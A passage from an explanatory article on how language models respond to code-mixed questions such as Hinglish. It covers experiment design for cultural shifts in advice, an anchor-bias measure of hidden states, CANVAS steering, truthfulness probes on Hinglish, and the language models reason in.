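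The experiment should also include requests for advice. A model might answer 8 on the scale and still tell the woman in the boyfriend query to wait until her parents agree. Bilingual readers could judge whether each piece of advice treats the parents' approval as necessary, without knowing which version of the question it answered.

### Where a mixed answer falls

Suppose the average scores are 6.0 in English, 4.0 in Hindi and 4.5 in Hinglish. The position of the mixed answer between the other two is

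position = (mixed − English) / (Hindi − English)

which here is (4.5 − 6.0) / (4.0 − 6.0) = 0.75. A position of 0 matches the English answer and a position of 1 the Hindi one, so the Hinglish answer is three quarters of the way to Hindi.

A Hinglish score of 3.0 gives a position of 1.5, which is beyond Hindi, so no average of the English and Hindi answers could produce it. The model might associate Hinglish with a group it represents as more traditional than Hindi speakers in general. A score of 7.0 gives −0.5, on the far side of English. This could be plausible because people who write Hinglish may be younger and more urban than the average Hindi speaker, and may care less about permission than the writers of much English text.

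The result depends on which script the Hindi prompts use. If the 4.0 came from Devanagari and romanised Hindi scored 5.0, the same Hinglish score of 4.5 has a position of (4.5 − 6.0) / (5.0 − 6.0) = 1.5 on the romanised scale. The same answers therefore fall inside the range between the English and Hindi scores with Devanagari, but outside it with romanised Hindi. Romanised Hindi is the fairer comparison for the effect of mixing, but a careful report would give both results.

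The Hinglish effect can also be compared with the effect of naming the country in English. If adding "I live in India" to the English question lowers the score from 6.0 to 3.5, the 1.5-point drop for Hinglish is 60% as large as the drop from stating where the user lives. Another version could add "I live in New Jersey" to the Hinglish question. If the score stayed at 4.5, the language would be outweighing the user's stated location, much as in the examples from Resck and colleagues where Spanish questions produced Cervantes for supposedly British users.

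### When the ratio breaks down

The formula divides by the gap between the Hindi and English scores, so it fails when that gap is small. With scores of 5.0 in English, 4.9 in Hindi and 4.7 in Hinglish, the position is 3. If the Hindi average came out just 0.2 higher on another day, at 5.1, the position would be −3. If the Hindi and English scores are equal, the position is undefined.

A less obvious problem is that random variation makes a model unaffected by language look, on a typical question, like one that blends two cultures equally. If the model's three scores differ only by chance, swapping the English and Hindi scores doesn't change how likely each result is. The swap turns a position of *r* into 1 − *r*, so positions above and below 0.5 are equally common and the median is 0.5.

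The remedy is to calculate positions only for questions on which English and Hindi clearly differ. The experimenter should use one set of runs to choose those questions and another to calculate the positions, since otherwise some questions would qualify by luck. Adding up the differences across questions before dividing also helps. Suppose the shift from English is 1.5 for Hinglish and 2.0 for Hindi on one question, and 0.3 and 0.1 in the same direction on another. The average of the two positions, 0.75 and 3, is about 1.9. Adding first gives 1.8 / 2.1, or about 0.86, which is much less sensitive to the question on which English and Hindi barely differ.

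An average can also hide differences between runs. If half the Hinglish answers are 4 and half are 6, the average is 5 and the position is 0.5, just as if every answer had been 5. But in the first case, a user would get either the typical Hindi answer or the typical English one at random. The experimenter has to look at the individual scores to tell these cases apart.

Poor comprehension is the most serious problem for Hindi, given the low agreement that Farid and colleagues found. A model that answers 8 in English but understands so little of the Hindi that it picks a number at random will average about 5.5 in Hindi, and will seem to have become more traditional. Asking the question in reverse would expose this. A model with a consistent view should give opposite scores to the statements that a woman needs her parents' permission to move in and that it is fine for her to move in without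 it, while a model that is guessing will average about 5.5 on both.

### Adapt, keep a default, or ask

Even a clear result would leave open whether a model *should* let mixed language change its advice. One answer is that it should, because the supposedly neutral alternative usually reflects somebody else's culture. The surveys support this argument. Haslett and colleagues found that models made in both China and the United States answered more like Americans, with or without an assigned nationality. A model that ignores the Hinglish in the boyfriend query will therefore still give advice that reflects a culture. It will probably treat the decision as the woman's own, which may be right for her but which many families in Delhi and New Jersey would dispute.

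The case against adapting to a user's presumed culture is that mixing languages is a weak clue to that culture, and some people may react against the cultural frame a language brings to mind. The Straattaal experiment also suggests that models link ways of speaking with social groups, so adapting could easily become stereotyping. Users would have little chance to object, since answers rarely mention the assumptions behind them.

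Bad guesses could also change how people write. In *Est-ce que vous compute?* (2022), the philosophers Arianna Falbo and Travis LaCroix use "cultural code-switching" broadly, to mean adjusting one's speech, behaviour and appearance to a social setting. They warn that AI systems may lead people from marginalised groups to silence themselves, which they call "cultural smothering". A woman who learned that she got more useful advice in standard English might stop writing Hinglish to chatbots, whether the worse advice came from a stereotype or from a default that worked badly for her.

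Asking avoids the guess but takes up the user's time. Whether it is worth doing depends on how likely a guess is to be wrong and how much a wrong one would cost:

ask if (chance that the guess is wrong × cost of a wrong answer) > cost of asking

Suppose a guess has a 30% chance of being wrong and asking a question causes the user 1 unit of annoyance. For the birthday present, where a wrong answer might do 2 units of harm, the expected loss from guessing is 0.6, so the model should guess. For the boyfriend query, where bad advice might do 20 units of harm, the expected loss is 6, so it should ask. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why a single policy for every request would work badly.

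A model can treat users unfairly if it asks people who write in Hinglish to explain where they come from before it helps them, but answers people who write in English straight away. The English writers may also need to be asked, since a woman in Delhi can write standard English and still want her parents' blessing. It would be fairer to ask users about their background whenever the advice depends on it, whatever language they write in.

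The dispute is easier to resolve if style and norms are treated separately. A model does little harm if it copies a fluent user's mix of languages imperfectly. It has less evidence for adopting a set of norms based on that mix, and doing so can cause more harm. A model could reply to the boyfriend query in relaxed Hinglish and ask, "Have you already decided to move, or do you want your parents to agree first?" This question would suit both the student in Delhi and the nurse in New Jersey, and neither would have to say where she is from.

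## Measurements inside the model

All the evidence described so far comes from what models write. Inside a model, each layer represents every token of a question as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Later layers use these numbers to work out the answer, so comparing the hidden states for two questions gives some idea of how similarly the model processes them. Researchers can do this only with models they can run themselves, which rules out GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

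### How anchor bias works

In June 2026, Park, Yoon and colleagues published *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*. They tested whether a model's hidden state for a mixed-language question is closer to its hidden state for the English version or for the version in the other language. They used questions from CodeMixQA that mix English with one of nine other languages, including Hindi and Spanish but not Tagalog. Each question had four versions, as in their Korean example.

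| Version | Question |
|---|---|
| English | Who wrote Pride and Prejudice? |
| Mixed, English grammar | Who wrote 오만과 편견? |
| Mixed, Korean grammar | 누가 Pride and Prejudice를 썼나요? |
| Korean | 누가 오만과 편견을 썼나요? |

For each version, the researchers averaged the hidden states of all the question's tokens, one layer at a time. They compared the averages using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Anchor bias is the difference between two such similarities:

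anchor bias = cos(English, mixed) − cos(other language, mixed)

A positive anchor bias means that the mixed question is closer to the English version than to the Korean one. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, and the English version was (1, 0), the Korean version (0, 1) and the mixed version (0.8, 0.6). The mixed version's similarity would be 0.8 to English and 0.6 to Korean, so its anchor bias would be 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2.

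In real models, even unrelated questions have very similar hidden states. Their average cosine similarity was 0.79 in Aya Expanse 8B and 0.98 in Qwen3 30B, so a difference of 0.01 is trivial in the first model and substantial in the second. To make models comparable, Park and colleagues rescaled each similarity *s* using the average for unrelated questions, *μ*:

normalised similarity = (*s* − *μ*) / (1 − *μ*)

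Subtracting one normalised similarity from the other cancels the *μ* in the numerators and leaves the raw anchor bias divided by 1 − *μ*. With these averages, a raw bias of 0.01 becomes about 0.05 in Aya and 0.48 in Qwen3. The researchers did this calculation separately for each layer and averaged the results over the upper half of the model.

### Results in ten models

The ten models had between 4 billion and 70 billion parameters. They had to answer every question in English, whatever language it was in. F1 measures how many words their answers shared with the correct answer.

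| Version of the question | Mean anchor bias | Mean F1 (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| English | | 14.8 |
| Mixed, English grammar | +0.246 | 11.3 |
| Mixed, other language's grammar | −0.320 | 8.7 |
| Other language | | 6.7 |

All ten models had a positive bias with English grammar and a negative one with the other language's grammar. Qwen3.6 35B scored −1.011, which accounts for much of the size of the negative average. The other nine average −0.243, about as far from zero as the result for English grammar.

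The sign of the bias is less consistent when the results are split by language. Only Chinese, Spanish, Urdu and French show the overall pattern. Hindi mixtures were closer to English with either grammar (+2.30 and +0.53), while Korean mixtures were closer to Korean with either grammar (−0.26 and −1.97). A variant of the measure also gave four of eight models a negative bias with English grammar, including two Llama models whose bias was positive in the main results.

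The difference between the two grammars is much more reliable. In every model and all nine languages, mixed questions were closer to English when they used English grammar than when they used the other language's grammar. The same pattern appeared when Spanish replaced English as the reference language and, in one model, when Arabic, Hindi, Korean or Chinese did, so it is not specific to English.

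Some models also send each token to a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. In three such models, questions with English grammar used a selection of experts more like the one used for plain English, and questions with the other language's grammar used a selection more like the one used for that language. *Code-Switching Reveals Anchor Bias in Multilingual Large Language Models*, a version of the paper listed by ICML 2026, also reports this result.

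Models tended to lose less accuracy when a mixed question was closer to English (a correlation of 0.485). But closeness to English can't be the only factor, because questions with randomly switched words were closer to English than questions mixed to sound natural (an average bias of −0.026 against −0.103), yet models lost more F1 on them (5.2 points against 4.4).

### Separating words, grammar and script

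Questions with English grammar usually contain more English. In the study, English made up 59% of the tokens in those questions and 40% in the others, and this alone could explain the difference in bias. Park and colleagues repeated the comparison using only questions that were 45% to 55% English. The gap between the two grammars fell from 1.30 to 0.38 in Aya and from 1.74 to 0.55 in Qwen3.5 9B. The share of English therefore matters a great deal, since about 70% of the gap disappeared, but the remaining gap was still statistically clear in both models.

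Another control kept the words but changed their order. On a scale where plain English scores +1 and plain Korean −1, English words in a Korean-like order averaged +0.65 in three models, and Korean words in an English-like order averaged −0.88. Neither average crossed zero, and the researchers concluded that the language of the words sets the direction of the bias, while grammar changes its size.

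This control changes only the word order, so it can't show how much small grammatical words, such as *ko* and *ke saath* in the boyfriend query, contribute. English words in Korean order are also odd, which may account for some of the shift.

To test the effect of script, the researchers gave Aya 49 mixed Hindi questions in both Devanagari and Latin letters. The gap between the two grammars was 1.08 in Devanagari and 3.74 in Latin letters. Most of the increase came from questions with Hindi grammar, whose bias went from −1.02 to −3.03. Latin letters therefore didn't make Hindi look like English inside this model, and the romanised questions were, if anything, further from English. However, 49 questions and one model are limited evidence for a claim about Hinglish.

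Anchor bias is also a poor predictor of the language a model will answer in. Chinese mixtures with English grammar had a bias of +1.00, yet Oh and colleagues found that models often answered such questions in Chinese. They also found that surface cues such as the last word helped predict the choice. The two studies used different models, and Park and colleagues told theirs to answer in English, so nobody has yet compared anchor bias with the language models choose freely.

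### Pulling a question towards English

If closeness to English helps a model answer, then moving a mixed-language question's hidden states towards English should improve the model's score. Park and colleagues built CANVAS (Contextual Anchor-based Neural Vector Alignment Steering) to do this. It changes only the hidden states in the last 30% of layers, not the text or the model's weights.

CANVAS labels each token in the question as English, the other language or neither. In each of those layers, it averages the hidden states of the English tokens, then blends this average into the state of every token from the other language:

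new state = (1 − *α*) × old state + *α* × average English state

The strength *α* depends on a score for how far the question already leans towards English:

*α* = 0.45 − 1.5 × score, kept between 0.05 and 0.75

One Korean-English question was about when a fire damaged the Süleymaniye mosque. Its score of −0.396 gives a strength of 1.04, which CANVAS capped at 0.75, so each Korean token kept a quarter of its own state and took the rest from the English average. Llama 3.1 8B then changed its answer from 2019 to the correct year, 1660. In a Spanish-English question about a fashion designer, the same strength changed the answer from 2018, which was correct, to 2017.

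CANVAS raised the average F1 from 8.8 to 9.6 across 13 models and four kinds of mixing. Every model improved on average, though the gain was not statistically significant in two of them. The largest gains came on questions with the other language's grammar. For the ten models in the earlier comparison, these gains averaged about 1.5 points, roughly a quarter of the drop from plain English on such questions. CANVAS also raised accuracy on questions about Indonesian-English and Hausa-English conversations written by people, by an average of 2.6 percentage points across four models.

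This is better evidence that a model's internal state affects its accuracy than the correlation is, because it is an intervention. Preparing the model to write English doesn't fully explain the gain, since Qwen3.5 9B still gained 0.4 to 0.5 points when it had to answer in Korean or Spanish.

The role of the question's own English words is less clear. In a test on Qwen3 30B, CANVAS raised F1 from 6.81 to 8.75, but an English average from an unrelated question raised it to 8.65. Almost all the benefit may therefore come from a general shift towards English-like states. A random direction raised F1 to 8.18 in the same test, although random directions added only 0.13 points on average in the main comparison of 13 models.

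CANVAS as described would probably have no effect on the boyfriend query. For Hindi, it labels words by script, so it would treat *mummy*, *kaise* and *bataun* as English because they are in Latin letters. A version for everyday Hinglish would need to recognise romanised Hindi.

### What the pull might remove

With a better labelling program, CANVAS would average "boyfriend", "move" and "in" and blend the result into the hidden states of *mummy papa* and *kaise bataun*. This might help a model understand the question, but it might also weaken any associations with families that the Hindi words had triggered. The tests of CANVAS couldn't detect such a loss, because they used questions with a fixed answer, such as the year of a fire, or asked a model to identify the topic of a conversation.

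Whether CANVAS removes cultural content is untested. The nearest evidence comes from *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (2025), which studied methods that make a model represent different languages more alike. These methods consistently helped models carry general knowledge from one language to another, but made their answers less specific to each language's culture. Steering the two kinds of knowledge at different layers recovered some, but not all, of the lost cultural content, which suggests that the alignment had suppressed the recovered part without erasing it.

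That study didn't test CANVAS, which intervenes on one question at a time and leaves the model unchanged. A useful test would be the festival question from EnKoQA, which Solar answered correctly only when the question included the Korean names. If pulling those names towards English brought back the wrong answer, and the same happened on many similar questions, a company would have to weigh that loss against the gains on general facts.

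### A signal of truthfulness in Hinglish

Researchers can also look for a particular kind of information in hidden states by training a probe, a simple classifier that takes them as input. Singh (2026), in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was hallucinated or faithful to a passage it had just read. Singh mainly tested whether a probe trained on plain Hindi or plain English still worked on Hinglish.

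Singh made the Hinglish from 2,242 Hindi passages and questions, aiming to replace 40% of the nouns, verbs and other content words with English ones from a dictionary. The grammar and small grammatical words stayed in Hindi. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B.

On Hinglish, the probes had AUROC scores between 0.876 and 0.991. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen faithful answer above a randomly chosen hallucinated one, so guessing would score 0.5. Probes trained on Hindi beat those trained on English in all six comparisons. Singh suggests this is because the Hinglish kept Hindi's grammar and most of its words.

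A simpler possible explanation is that the probe had partly learned which questions a model tends to get wrong, since every Hinglish question was a rewritten version of a Hindi question in its training data. Testing the probe on Hinglish versions of questions that were not in its training data would show whether this is the case.

The labels are also doubtful, as the share of answers that counted as faithful suggests.

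| Model | English | Hindi | Hinglish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.4% | 24.2% | 24.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.5% | 3.3% | 5.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.9% | under 1% | under 1% |

An answer counted as faithful if it shared enough words with the reference answer. A correct answer in English would share almost none with a reference in Hindi, so it would count as a hallucination. If this happened often, the probes may have learned to recognise the language or wording of an answer, which is much easier than recognising its truth. Singh acknowledges that the measure can penalise correct answers, and that the probes had very few faithful examples to learn from in Hindi and Hinglish (only 17 for Mistral in Hindi).

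The similar rates for Hindi and Hinglish suggest that adding English words made little difference to these models' answers. But dictionary substitution is a crude imitation of how people mix languages, and Singh calls testing on natural Hinglish the most important next step.

### The language models reason in

On the CodeMixQA questions, models that wrote out their reasoning did so in English. Winata and colleagues had another model judge this reasoning, and it found more faults for mixed questions than for English ones, most often unsupported claims and unjustified conclusions. The faults were much less pronounced for questions in Latin letters than for those in Indian scripts.

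Models sometimes reason mainly in a language other than English. Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, collected about 7,000 examples from 15 models, using prompts that were each written in one of 18 languages. When the reasoning mixed languages, the main language was usually English, but it was often Chinese for prompts in Hindi, Arabic and Thai. Models often switched languages to quote or translate the user's words. Answers tended to be correct more often when the switches used the right words, and less often when the switches sounded more natural.

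A model may not reason in the language it is told to use, even when the instruction is explicit. Shafique and Marchisio (2026), in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, told models to reason and answer maths problems in a given language. Qwen3 30B Thinking never reasoned in Arabic at any difficulty level. Yet at the hardest level it gave at least 90% of its final answers in the requested language for each of the eight languages tested, so a reader could not tell from its Arabic answers alone that it had reasoned in English.

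The language a model reasons in can also change abruptly with difficulty. A small DeepSeek model reasoned in Bengali on 97.9% of the easiest Bengali problems but only 1.6% of those one level harder. Its accuracy was slightly higher on the harder problems, at 50.9% compared with 47.5%. Shafique and Marchisio attribute such gains to the model switching to a language it handles better.

Reasoning in a mixture of languages may work better than reasoning in either one alone. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) describes models trained to reason mainly in English while keeping names, quotations and key terms in Korean. These models scored higher than versions trained to reason only in English or only in Korean. Keeping the Korean terms avoids losses like the one that occurred when a festival's name was translated as "the first full moon of the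 lunar year".

None of these studies tested whether the language of reasoning changes advice about parents or money. To find out, an experimenter could keep the boyfriend query and the language of the reply fixed, make the model reason in English on some runs and in Hindi on others, and have bilingual readers compare the advice.

### Closeness to a language is not a cultural frame

An anchor bias towards Hindi doesn't mean that a model applies Indian norms. The hidden states of two Hindi questions may be similar because the questions share words, script or word order, and a question about the author of *Pride and Prejudice* hardly involves norms. Likewise, a model that reasons in Chinese about a Hindi prompt doesn't necessarily apply Chinese ideas about the family.

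Anchor bias can't identify a blend of two frames either. A mixed question has a bias of zero whether its similarity to both the English and Hindi versions is 0.9 or 0.2. At 0.9, it closely resembles both versions, but at 0.2 it resembles neither and might have a frame of its own.

An experimenter looking for a cultural frame inside a model would have to vary the culture while keeping the language the same. They could ask many questions in English about family, money and food, adding "I live in India" to some and "I live in New Jersey" to others, then train a probe to tell the two sets apart and test it on new topics. They could then remove the statements about location, ask the same questions in Hinglish, and check whether the hidden states moved towards the Indian set. Even then, the probe might have learned only to recognise a mention of India. The experimenter would also need to shift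 the hidden states of a plain English question towards the Indian set and check whether the answer gave more weight to the parents' approval.
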